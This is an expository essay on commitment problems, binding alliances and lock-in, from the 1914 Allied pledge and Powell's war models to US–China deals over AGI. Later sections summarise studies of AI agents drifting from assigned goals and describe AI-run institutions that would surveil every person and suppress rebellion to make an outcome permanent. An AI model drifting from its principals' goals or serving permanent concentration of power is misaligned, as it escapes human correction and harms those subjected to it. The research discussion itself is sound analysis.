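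The room for an equal deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clear.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 |

If the US had a 90 per cent chance of winning, it would still accept an equal split. At 99 per cent it would refuse, and China could get at most 880. Forethought calculates that an equal split is possible as long as each side has at least about an 8 per cent chance of winning.

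These gains depend on how much each side dislikes risk. A government that valued the ten-thousandth unit as much as the first would value an even gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the deal, but it might still sign to avoid the losses the struggle itself would cause. A government that was sure of winning would not sign, even if it was wrong. Two governments that each put their own chances at 99 per cent would both demand at least 9,120 of the 10,000 units.

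Forethought suggests that the parties could enforce such a deal by growing in step, so that neither ever gains enough from a single breach to escape retaliation. This could require them to remain vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The arrangement would fail if either party could secretly build the technology it needed to break away.

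A fixed term would make the deal less frightening to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, which probably made signing easier for governments that did not know what the continent's resources would be worth. But if a deal between the US and China expired when the US had become 99 per cent likely to win, China would be negotiating for 880 instead of 5,000. Both countries would know this beforehand and might spend the term preparing for the next negotiation.

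The main argument for waiting is that people may sign away things whose value they do not yet understand. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Forethought proposes several safeguards for private deals about the future, such as letting people stake no more than perhaps 10 per cent of their future resources, and letting a later judge cancel deals that were unwise given what people could have known at the time.

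Readers suggested alternatives when Forethought and finm (2026) posted a summary as *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*. OscarD proposed that the US and China build a single AI system together, with some influence for each, instead of dividing the future into two camps that might later fight. The two governments might agree on how the system should reason about morality because each would expect it to conclude that its own views were right. Michael Dickens preferred an agreement not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do so safely.

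Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that the parties settle only general principles now and trust wiser successors to work out fair terms. This would reduce the risk of a permanent mistake, but it has the same weakness as an exit clause. By the time anyone interpreted the principles, one side might be strong enough to choose the interpreter. A party that expected to be weaker would have good reason to insist on a definite share, even if nobody yet knew what it would be worth.

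## Bargaining during a war between bound alliances

Deals made in advance will not prevent every war. Suppose A and B have allied and are fighting C over a prize worth 100. If the war continues to the end, each side will lose another 10. A and B together have a 70 per cent chance of winning, while A alone would have a 40 per cent chance.

### What an enemy would pay to split an alliance

Fighting on is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to A and B together, and 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to C. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives the allies more than 60 and C more than 20, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. If B left the war, the range would move in C's favour.

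| | A and B fight together | A fights alone |
|---|---|---|
| C's chance of winning | 30% | 60% |
| Value to C of fighting on | 20 | 50 |
| Value to C's enemies of fighting on | 60 | 30 |
| Bargaining range | C gets 20 to 40 | C gets 50 to 70 |

B's departure would raise the value of C's war from 20 to 50, so C would pay B up to 30 for a separate peace, which one ally makes with the enemy without its partners. If the two sides always settled in the middle of the range, A's side would get 70 with B and 40 without it, so A would also pay up to 30 to keep B. Bidding between A and C could earn B nearly 30 whichever side it chose.

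If B cannot break its bond and C knows this, C has no reason to offer B anything to leave. C also demands less in a settlement. If C expected to win B over for 15, it would hope to end up with 60 − 15 = 45 and would refuse a settlement of 30. Once C knows that B cannot leave, its alternative to settling is a war worth 20, so it prefers the 30.

The bond also changes how A treats B. A no longer has to match C's offers, so B gets only what the pact guarantees. If the pact left the division of the spoils for later, A could offer B very little, or send B's troops to the most dangerous part of the front. B should therefore negotiate its terms before it signs. Russia had more leverage than B in the First World War. In March 1915, Britain and France agreed that Russia could have Constantinople and the Turkish Straits, partly because they feared that it might otherwise make peace with Germany.

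Whether the bond shortens the war depends on what was prolonging it. Suppose each extra month of fighting reduces C's payoff by 1, and C thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each month that B will leave, which would improve C's settlement from 30 to 60. C's expected gain from waiting another month is then 0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is more than the loss of 1, so C fights on. It would settle if it put the chance below 3⅓ per cent. Hopes like this can last until the end of a war. When President Roosevelt died in April 1945, Hitler and Goebbels hoped that the alliance against Germany would break up, as the alliance against Frederick the Great had after Empress Elizabeth's death.

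A bond can also prolong a war if neither ally may make peace without the other. Suppose A and B each insist on 45. That would leave C with 10, and C would rather fight for 20. One of the allies has to reduce its demand, but each has a reason to wait for the other to do so. B would also have to keep fighting even when exhausted, unless A released it.

### The pledge of September 1914

On 5 September 1914, a month into the First World War, Britain, France and Russia promised "not to conclude peace separately during the present war" (*Declaration Between the United Kingdom, France, and Russia*, UK Treaty Series, 1915). They also agreed that none of them would demand peace terms without the prior agreement of the others. The first promise was meant to stop Germany from using concessions to draw one of them out of the war, and the second gave each ally a veto over the others' terms.

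German newspapers had suggested that Germany would first punish France and then offer it generous terms to change sides against Britain. In a cable from London, printed in the Stratford Evening Post's *Allies' Declaration* (1914), the writer expected the pledge to end this idea. The London *Times*, however, remarked that the pledge stated only what everyone outside the German Foreign Office already knew, though it might reassure Belgium and Serbia.

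*Declaration by which Great Britain, France, Italy, Japan, and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1915) records that Japan joined the pledge in October 1915 and Italy joined later. Only the allies' own interests and reputations enforced the pledge, but it held for more than three years. In 1915 Germany approached Nicholas II through a Danish intermediary, but he refused to abandon his allies. The Provisional Government that replaced him in March 1917 also stayed in the war.

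The Bolsheviks, who took power that November, had never made the promise and did not consider themselves bound by it. They agreed to an armistice in December and signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk with Germany and its allies on 3 March 1918. Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands because it could no longer defend itself, whereas in the example of a separate peace, C pays B to leave. A commitment device could have prevented Russia's exit only by surviving the revolution and making Russia fight on after much of its army had disintegrated.

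Germany moved troops west and launched a major offensive within three weeks, but it had lost the war by November. The other allies did not collapse when one left, partly because the United States had joined the war in 1917.

The veto also mattered in early 1917, when Emperor Charles of Austria-Hungary secretly told the French he would support their claim to Alsace-Lorraine, which Germany had taken in 1871. Britain and France were interested, but Italy objected because it had entered the war for Austrian territory that Charles did not want to give up. The talks failed, and the war with Austria-Hungary continued for another year and a half. Charles might have backed out anyway, since he was reluctant to break with Germany, but Italy's claims made an early peace much harder to reach.

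### Why a side that expects to weaken fights now

C may refuse a reasonable settlement even when it has no hope of splitting the alliance, because it fears its enemies will demand more once they are stronger. Powell models this by treating the prize as an income that two sides divide every year. Either side can go to war to settle the division for good, but neither can commit to a future division.

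Suppose the income is 100 a year, and war would cost each side the equivalent of 10 a year. C faces A alone and has a 60 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 50 a year to C and 30 to A. Both know that C's chance will fall to 30 per cent next year. They would both accept an equal split for ever. But next year war will be worth 60 to A, and A will then refuse to take less. C can count on at most 40 a year from that point. Even if A gave C the entire 100 this year, C would average only

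0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 40 = 43

a year at a discount factor of 0.95. Fighting now is worth 50, so C attacks.

Under Powell's general condition, the sides cannot avoid war when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the income left after each side receives what it could get by fighting. Here the surplus is 100 − 50 − 30 = 20, while the value of war to A rises by 30. If C's chance had fallen only to 45 per cent, that value would have risen by 15, and A could have kept the peace by leaving C slightly more than 50 a year.

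Powell argues that commitment problems explain long wars better than private information does. Fighting reveals how strong each side is, so a war caused by uncertainty should end once both sides have learned this. The 78 interstate wars that Powell cites, from 1816 to 1985, lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time both sides usually knew each other's abilities well.

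More knowledge can even lead to war. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939, British leaders grew more confident that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, and they prepared to fight. If they had known what he wanted a few years earlier, they might have gone to war sooner.

Powell's account leaves open how a war of this kind ends. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev 2006) takes up that question by modeling war as a series of battles between two sides that know everything about each other. Both want peace so much that neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack, so each is tempted to launch one. As the fighting destroys what they are competing for, they have less to gain from a surprise attack, and eventually each can trust the other to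 keep the peace. If the two sides could bind themselves, they could have that peace without the destruction.

Historical wars have several causes at once, so the theory is hard to test on them. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, therefore created the two main causes, commitment problems and private information, separately in the laboratory. The commitment problem made players fight much more often, but private information made no significant difference when power was about to shift. Private information may still cause conflict where power is stable, since this result covers only games with shifting power.

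Quek also examined Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, to see whether the laboratory finding was realistic. The United States had cut off most of Japan's oil that summer and was building warships much faster than Japan could. Japanese leaders knew they might lose a long war, but they expected their position to worsen every month they waited.

### Attacking before an alliance takes effect

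When B joins A, C's chance of winning falls from 60 to 30 per cent, so C has a reason to attack A before the alliance is ready. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why such attacks are rare. They looked at wars between 1817 and 2007 and found little evidence that any began as an attempt to stop an alliance from forming.

In their model, two prospective allies try each year to bring their alliance into force, and succeed with probability r. The delay might come from domestic politics or the work of making two armies compatible. If an attempt fails, the allies propose a division to the enemy for that year, and the enemy can accept it or go to war. Once the alliance is in force, the allies give the enemy only as much as it could get by fighting.

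For C, war is worth 50 before the alliance and 20 after it. To keep the peace while they wait, the allies must give C, each year,

50 + 0.95 × r × 30 / 0.05.

| Yearly chance that the alliance takes effect | What C must get each year until then | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.5 | 0 |
| 8.8% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 107 | 90% |
| 50% | 335 | 50% |
| 90% | 563 | 10% |

When the alliance forms slowly, the allies can compensate C in advance for its later losses. When r is above about 8.8 per cent a year, C would need more than the whole prize, so it attacks as soon as the first attempt fails. As r rises further, C has more reason to attack, but the allies also become more likely to succeed before it can.

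Allies can avoid the danger by limiting how strong the alliance will be or how quickly it forms. With a safe, slow alliance, C gets the equivalent of 50 a year on average and A's side gets the other 50. With a fast one, A's side gets 80 if the first attempt succeeds, but A gets only 30 if it fails. Ignoring the cost of setting up the alliance, A should choose the fast one only if the chance of immediate success is more than 40 per cent.

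Benson and Smith illustrate the safe approach with German unification in 1990, which brought the territory of East Germany into NATO. The Soviet Union received large loans, and the negotiators agreed limits on NATO troops and a timetable for Soviet forces to withdraw. In 1954, by contrast, Communist China shelled Quemoy and other islands held by Taiwan's government. Many scholars regard the shelling as an attempt to prevent a defence treaty between Taiwan and the United States. The two governments signed the treaty that December.

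Since Benson and Smith wrote, Vladimir Putin has justified Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine partly by the prospect that Ukraine would join NATO. Ukraine was not close to membership, and Putin also denied that it was a real nation, so the case does not fit their model neatly. But it suggests that the threat of an alliance can at least contribute to a war.

Permanent commitment would make this problem worse in one respect. C might tolerate an ordinary alliance because it could collapse within ten years, but C could not expect that of a permanent one, so it has more to lose by waiting. C would have no chance to intervene if A and B could make their pact permanent secretly in an afternoon, whereas if they had to spend years building and testing a machine to enforce it, C would know how long it had to intervene.

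### If enemies can bind themselves too

Suppose first that allies can bind themselves to one another but enemies cannot, perhaps because allies let each other inspect their armed forces and minds while enemies refuse. The allies A and B offer C a peace that leaves it 30 a year if it hands over its border forts. Without the forts, C's chance of winning a later war would fall from 30 to 5 per cent. War would then be worth 85 a year to the allies, so C could expect to keep at most 15. C does better to fight now, which is worth 20 a year to it.

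C also has a strong reason to find a permanent partner, which may lead to two blocs, each certain of its own members but unable to trust the other. Powell identifies the cost of guarding against an enemy as a separate cause of war, because a side may decide that trying to eliminate a threat is cheaper than deterring it for ever. Permanent guards cost A and B the equivalent of 240 today, so they would gain from a war that was sure to destroy C and cost them less than that.

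If enemies could bind themselves too, these reasons for fighting would disappear. A and B could promise C 30 a year whatever happened to its forts, and C would accept, because 30 is more than 20. C could promise not to attack, and A and B could send their guards home. A rising power could guarantee a declining one its present share, and neither side in a crisis would have to fear a surprise attack.

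Binding promises would even help with a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. Powell points out that war over such a prize is a destructive lottery. If A and B have a 70 per cent chance of winning it by force, they could draw lots with their enemy at the same odds and avoid the destruction. Without a binding promise, the loser of the draw would probably refuse to hand the prize over. Binding arbitration similarly saves two companies the expense of a trial, because the losing company cannot ignore the ruling.

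Some causes of war would remain. Each side might still misjudge the other's strength, and the two might argue for a long time over permanent terms. Binding promises between enemies would also make it easier to split an alliance whose members had not yet bound themselves to each other. At present, if C offers A's ally B a share of the prize over the next twenty years, B has to worry that C will stop paying once A has lost. B would find the offer much more tempting if C could bind itself to pay.

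### Promising restraint before becoming powerful

A promise of peace is hardest to believe when the country making it is about to become much stronger than all the others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether the United States could make a believable promise before it developed AI that outperformed people at most or all mental work. Rivals might fear that this AI would give the US a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every area indefinitely. Patell and Guest are far from sure that such an advantage is possible, but a government that feared for its country's survival might attack before the US developed the AI, even at the risk of nuclear war.

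They give two reasons a promise might not be credible. A penalty that seems severe today might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The government's intentions might also change, because new leaders took office or because the same leaders became more ambitious once they had the power.

Making a sacrifice in advance would not prove good intentions. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to a restrained government and 80 to an aggressive one, which could go on to dominate its rivals. The aggressive government would make any sacrifice that the restrained one would. A sacrifice is informative only if it depends on how the US later behaves. Damage to its reputation does depend on this, but American voters might not punish a broken promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be strong enough to do so.

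A deposit would work better, but the US could wait until it got the money back and then attack. Patell and Guest suggest that the US permanently keep many AI chips in a country it does not control. The US could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its word. Losing the chips might still be a small loss compared with what the US stood to gain by attacking.

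Rivals would be more reassured if the US could not attack at all. Engineers might build weapons that fire only in response to aggression, or AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also have to check that the US had no secret systems without these limits, and that each generation of AI passed the limits on to the next.

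For the near future, Patell and Guest propose a combination of weaker measures. The US could require consultation with Congress before any first strike, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They warn that some measures could backfire. For example, new rules for AI-designed weapons might convince rivals that such weapons were about to arrive.

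These measures are more likely to work if rivals are uncertain about the threat. Suppose a rival would attack if it put its risk of destruction above 20 per cent. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the US would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that the US would use it. The risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 per cent, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduced the chance of use to 60 per cent, the risk would fall to 18 per cent and the rival would hold back. If the rival were certain that the US would gain the advantage, the promises would have to reduce the chance of use to 20 per cent.

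### Fighting to prove reliability

The lack of binding promises can also cause a war between states that are not afraid of each other. Suppose B wants an alliance with A, but A is unsure whether B would fight for A. B is also in a dispute with C over something worth 100. B and C each have an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting whatever the outcome, so war is worth 40 to either. They would normally settle, with B getting between 40 and 60.

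Now suppose A will ally with B only if B fights C, and the alliance would be worth 30 to B. Fighting is then worth 40 + 30 = 70 to B. C can get 40 by fighting, so it will concede at most 60, which is too little to prevent war. The war happens because A is uncertain about B, even if B and C know everything about each other and can divide the prize in any way. In this example, B and C fight whenever the alliance is worth more to B than their combined war costs of 20.

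A can treat the war as good evidence of its ally's reliability only if an unreliable ally would have accepted C's offer. An ally that cared little about opposing C would usually decide the war was not worth fighting, but it might still join in if A's support were valuable enough.

China's intervention in the Korean War seems to have had this motive among others. Mao wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union and economic help, but Stalin doubted his loyalty to the communist cause. In early 1950, partly to test Mao, Stalin let him approve or veto North Korea's plan to invade the South, and Mao approved it. Mao sent Chinese troops to fight the Americans that autumn, and Soviet aid increased greatly afterwards. He later recalled that Stalin did not fully trust him until China had intervened. But American forces were approaching the Chinese border, and that might have been enough by itself to bring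 China into the war.

A state can also prove itself by making concessions. Australia had opposed the economic recovery of Japan, its recent enemy, but accepted it in the 1951 peace treaty. Australia wanted an alliance with the United States, which wanted a strong Japan as a barrier to communism.

This cause of war would disappear if A could read B's mind and see that B was reliable, or if A could see that a binding pact prevented B from abandoning it. B would then not have to fight C to prove its reliability.

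### Whether alliances spread the crisis of 1914

The First World War is the usual example of the danger of rigid alliances. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and within eight days Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder compared the great powers to prisoners chained together, each pulling the next along. They argued that allies drag each other into war when there are several great powers and their leaders believe that attackers have the advantage.

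The treaties required much less than what happened. No treaty obliged Russia to defend Serbia. Germany had promised to help Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack, but in early July it went further and encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia. Britain had no treaty obligation to fight for France or Russia, and gave Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium as its reason for entering the war. Italy and Romania were allied with Germany and Austria-Hungary, but both stayed out of the war in 1914.

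The alliances probably had more effect through what governments expected of each other. German generals assumed that France would help Russia, so they planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, and a war in the east therefore began with an invasion in the west. The German general staff also expected Russia to be much stronger by 1917 and thought it better to fight sooner, which is the reasoning in Powell's model.

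Fear that an alliance would not last also played a part, and not only in Germany. Austrian leaders worried that Germany would think them weak and stop supporting them if they did not act against Serbia. If each had known the other could never leave, neither would have had this reason to take risks. But a pact that covered every war would have brought Italy and Romania into the war.

A firmer alliance between Britain and France might have prevented the First World War. Britain did not make clear until very late that it would fight, and German leaders hoped it would stay neutral. If Britain had publicly bound itself to defend France, Germany might have restrained Austria-Hungary in July 1914. But France and Russia might also have taken greater risks if they had been certain of British help.

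## How fixed alliances could lock in an outcome

If A and B defeat C and their alliance outlasts the war, it will also shape the peace. Whether it would settle the long-run outcome depends on how much must be fixed for an outcome to count as settled.

### Lock-in and path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and far fewer possibilities have more than a trivial probability afterwards. Probability here means the forecast of someone who had watched millions of similar civilisations but still could not predict things like the weather. Human extinction would be a lock-in event in this sense.

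The philosopher Toby Ord earlier called the future locked in when its key aspects are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on who is assumed to be able to make the change. Suppose A and B are bound at 44 each and may release each other whenever both agree, but it is very unlikely that both will ever want to. They could change the outcome at any time, so Ord's definition may not apply. The outcome is still locked in on the newer definition, because hardly any other outcome is likely.

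In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", which he finds awkward. An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes how good we can expect the future to be. The table shows how the two ideas can differ. A and C are fighting for supremacy with even odds, and the winner's society will eventually settle on one of four kinds of government.

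| Eventual government | Value | Chance if A wins | Chance if C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republic | 40 | 40% | 10% |
| Federation | 30 | 30% | 20% |
| Monarchy | 20 | 20% | 30% |
| Theocracy | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Average value | | 30 | 20 |

Before the war, each government has a 25 per cent chance. If A wins, all four are still possible, so its victory locks in very little, but it raises the expected value of the future from 25 to 30. If A's victory made a republic 97 per cent likely, it would also be a lock-in event. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence. Either country's government might later become unrecognisable, yet which country won could still matter for ever. In his view, lock-in as Finnveden and colleagues define it is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp line between the two.

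In an essay, the founder of Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of lock-in, uses "lock-in" for any feature of the world, typically a harmful one, that becomes stable for centuries or longer. The founder keeps this older word because it is succinct, but grants that MacAskill's term may be more precise.

Showing that an alliance would have lasting effects is much easier than showing that it would settle the outcome. A pact between A and B could permanently change the odds of different outcomes while leaving most of them possible.

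### Three patterns of alliance

Even a permanent alliance may leave some things free to change. Its membership, the division of resources and the values its members pursue can each become fixed without the others.

| Pattern | Membership | Division of resources | Values pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant bloc | Fixed by the pact | Fixed between members, while outsiders depend on them | Open, but with less outside pressure to change |
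| Two balanced blocs | Fixed by each pact | Fixed only while conquest does not pay | Each bloc can fix its own, unless competition changes them |
| Grand coalition | Everyone | Fixed if each member has a veto | Open, unless the treaty sets common rules |

Suppose A and B have disarmed C and dominate the world. Their pact fixes who belongs to the ruling bloc and what each member gets, but each can still change its own laws and beliefs. Without foreign rivals, they would have fewer reasons to do so, because such rivals have often forced change on societies that resisted it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Japan, which had almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people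 elsewhere were richer and happier. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, expected that a world state without rivals could easily follow the rule "Avoid all change", since it could stagnate without falling behind anyone.

A single dictator would narrow the range of futures further. MacAskill points out that a dictator could still choose to reflect or to give up power, so one person's victory would not immediately fix the outcome. But a dictator would never have to hear an opposing argument, and someone who seizes control of the world is more likely than most people to be cruel.

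Now suppose C finds a partner, D, and the two pairs are equally strong. Binding pacts fix the membership of both blocs, but the border between them stays fixed only while neither bloc could gain by attacking. Two blocs can also preserve two sets of values. Forethought counts this in favour of dividing power, because people could compare the two systems and the systems could trade with each other. The blocs could still race to claim resources that neither holds, such as those in space.

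A grand coalition includes everyone, and nobody can be outbid. If changes need unanimous consent, the division of 48, 48 and 4 from the original example could last indefinitely. The treaty would not by itself decide how the three powers used their shares. C could keep its own religion and laws, but A and B would direct 96 per cent of the resources.

The United States Senate shows how an early bargain can survive inside a larger union. In 1787 the small states insisted on equal representation, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest. The ratio is now nearly 70, and each state still has two senators.

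### What else has to stay fixed

A permanent pact settles the outcome only if its members' goals don't drift, no outsider becomes strong enough to upset the arrangement, and no new technology changes the balance of power. If each of these conditions had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in any year, the arrangement would have only a 5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the combined risk would have to be no more than about one in 1.4 million a year.

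No human government has come close to locking in an outcome. Finnveden and colleagues argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do so, because AGI would remove the main causes of past instability.

A text records only a small part of what its writers believed, so we can't learn from the Bible what its writers would have thought of a new technology. An institution could instead store an entire mind, either an AI trained to understand the founders' aims or a digital copy of a founder's brain, and consult it about each new case.

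An institution can keep digital data from decaying by storing several copies and restoring the majority version at every check. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, the majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 100,000, and with nine, about once in 80 million. This works only if the errors are independent. A meteor that hit the building would destroy every copy in it, so the institution would also keep copies in many distant places.

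Perfect storage does not prevent a system from changing its goals as it learns. People's values seem to be a mix of habits and intuitions that experience can alter, and the same may be true of an AGI's values. Goals also depend on concepts, such as "citizen" or "attack", whose meaning may shift as the world changes.

Experiments on current language models give some evidence on drift, though over single tasks and conversations rather than centuries. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes AI agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents mostly kept to the goal under pressure, but when they were given a record of weaker agents' work that already showed drift, they often drifted too. An institution that handed its records from one AI system to the next might pass on drift in the same way, even if each new system started out loyal.

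*Drift No More?* (2025) is more encouraging. In its experiments, drift over long conversations levelled off, and reminders of the goal lowered the level at which it settled. For example, if every round adds one unit of drift and removes a fifth of what has built up, drift settles at 5 units. If reminders remove half of it each round, drift settles at 2. A treaty that tolerates small departures might survive this, but because the drift never settles at zero, a rule that nobody may ever break could not.

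### Resets, supervision and outside threats

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution keep drift near zero by starting a fresh copy of the original AI for every important decision. The copy would know only what it needed to judge the case. The order of the arguments might sway a copy, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them compare their conclusions. Less experienced copies would supervise any systems that had to learn for long periods, and could report or reset them.

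It is not always clear what counts as drift. Suppose the founders told an AI to preserve democracy, and a century later it concludes that a person who makes a thousand digital copies should still have only one vote. It may have drifted or understood the founders correctly. One test is to give the original version a fair summary of the case and ask whether the newer version has broken a rule the original never wanted broken. If copies of the AI could not agree, a cautious institution could pick any option that avoided disaster and forbid its systems from reconsidering the question. An institution that feared drift enough could halt philosophy, or even technological progress.

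Loyal AI would also protect the institution from rebellion. Coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers and officials stop obeying. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a regime could secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters much more easily than from people. Finnveden and colleagues think that a dominant bloc would mainly have to stop others from building very destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space it did not control. If necessary, it could assign an AI to watch each person. They are least sure about cybersecurity, since one flaw shared by all the bloc's machines might disable them all at once.

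Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord puts the risk that one destroys civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. An institution run by machines should have a better chance, because asteroids and volcanic eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power.

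New technology has upset many old arrangements. Farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when people have invented every major technology. A dominant bloc might be secure before then, since no single invention is likely to let a powerless group overtake it. But if two blocs are evenly matched, either could lose everything to one breakthrough by the other.

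Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that an AI-run civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could refuse to change at all. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. They are less certain that people can give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, and they do not claim to have found every source of drift. These claims are about whether such an institution is feasible, not whether A and B would ever want to build one.

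### A lasting advantage for defenders

A standoff between two blocs can last indefinitely only if defending territory continues to take far fewer resources than conquering it. Castles and trenches once gave defenders this advantage, but attackers eventually found ways past them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could become permanent if defenders still had it when technology stopped advancing, and that they might have it in conflicts between star systems.

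Distance is the main reason. If an enemy ten light years away launched a missile at 90 per cent of the speed of light, it would take just over 11 years to arrive. The defender would see the launch after ten years and have about 13 months to deflect the missile. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but the attacker would have to use ten-year-old information to predict where the target would be ten years after firing. This is easy for a planet but very hard for a space station that changes course at random.

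Not everyone expects defenders to win. *colder war*, an essay on conflict in space, argues that mutual deterrence would fail there and that powers would strike pre-emptively. It contrasts conventional war, in which fortifications could delay an invasion, with nuclear war, in which the only defence is to dig as deep as possible. The danger seems greatest close to Earth, where distances are short and satellites follow predictable orbits. Two blocs that started on Earth would have to survive the period when both were still nearby before distance could protect them.

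If defenders do have the advantage in space, the first division of territory will matter a great deal. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, a bloc that could launch 90 per cent of the spacecraft might end up with about 90 per cent of the systems. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The blocs could trade afterwards, but the first allocation would decide what each had to trade. The division might happen soon after AGI, because MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small craft to every star system in the galaxy and every other galaxy within reach.

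### Lock-in by steps

A and B could start with an imperfect institution. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can guarantee themselves only ten years in power. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls from one step to the next. Suppose the first step has a 10 per cent chance of failure.

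| Steps completed | Years covered | Chance of getting this far if the risk stays at 10% per step | Chance if the risk halves at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 35% | 81% |
| 20 | about 10 million | 12% | 81% |

If the risk halves at each step, the government has an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. If the risk stays the same, the government will eventually fall, but it still has a one in eight chance of ruling for ten million years. These chances are high mainly because each step secures twice as long a period as the last. If each step secured only ten years, at the same risk, the government would have a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century.

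Lock-in is also easier to begin if it happens gradually. Finnveden and colleagues note that a group could spread out the cost, wait for better technology, and decide later exactly what it wanted to preserve. If AGI compressed decades of wars and inventions into a few years, leaders might take the first steps just to survive. So even a short treaty can be risky. If A and B signed for ten years and used the time to build machines that enforced their alliance, the alliance might become permanent before the treaty expired.

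MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely its possible values are spread) to shrink by about a third this century. He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, and he is not confident that any of the events that would cause the reduction will occur.

### Why a fixed alliance might still leave the outcome open

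A treaty may not cover what later becomes valuable. At the start of the twentieth century, nobody could legally own part of the radio spectrum. Forethought notes that the first American spectrum auction raised more than $600 million and that later ones raised tens of billions. A treaty from 1900 that divided all the world's land and sea would not have settled who owned the spectrum. If A, B and C have agreed to split the present prize 48, 48 and 4, and most wealth later comes from something else, they will have to bargain again. An AI interpreter might apply the old shares to the new resource, or it might reasonably conclude that the treaty does not cover it.

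Small differences in growth can also overturn a balance. If two equal blocs grow at 3 and 2.5 per cent a year, the faster one will have 62 per cent of their combined resources after a century and 92 per cent after five. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 per cent to perhaps 95 per cent. If such a country outgrew the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did, its share would reach about 75 per cent. That might still be enough to dominate. The growth a conqueror would need depends on weapons, since a country with a small economy and nuclear missiles is hard to coerce.

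The same thing can happen inside a bloc. A and B may fix their shares of the prize at 44 each, but not how they use the money. If A invests its share while B spends its own, B will eventually depend on A to honor a pact that A could ignore, unless something stronger than A enforces it.

A member may also change from within. Caplan thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, which suggests that rulers who did not age could keep their policies steady for much longer. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because rivals remove most of them first. Ending old age would therefore do little unless the ruler's guards and officials were also completely loyal. Designers might be able to ensure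 such loyalty, but MacAskill warns that each generation could then pass on its moral mistakes along with its loyalties.

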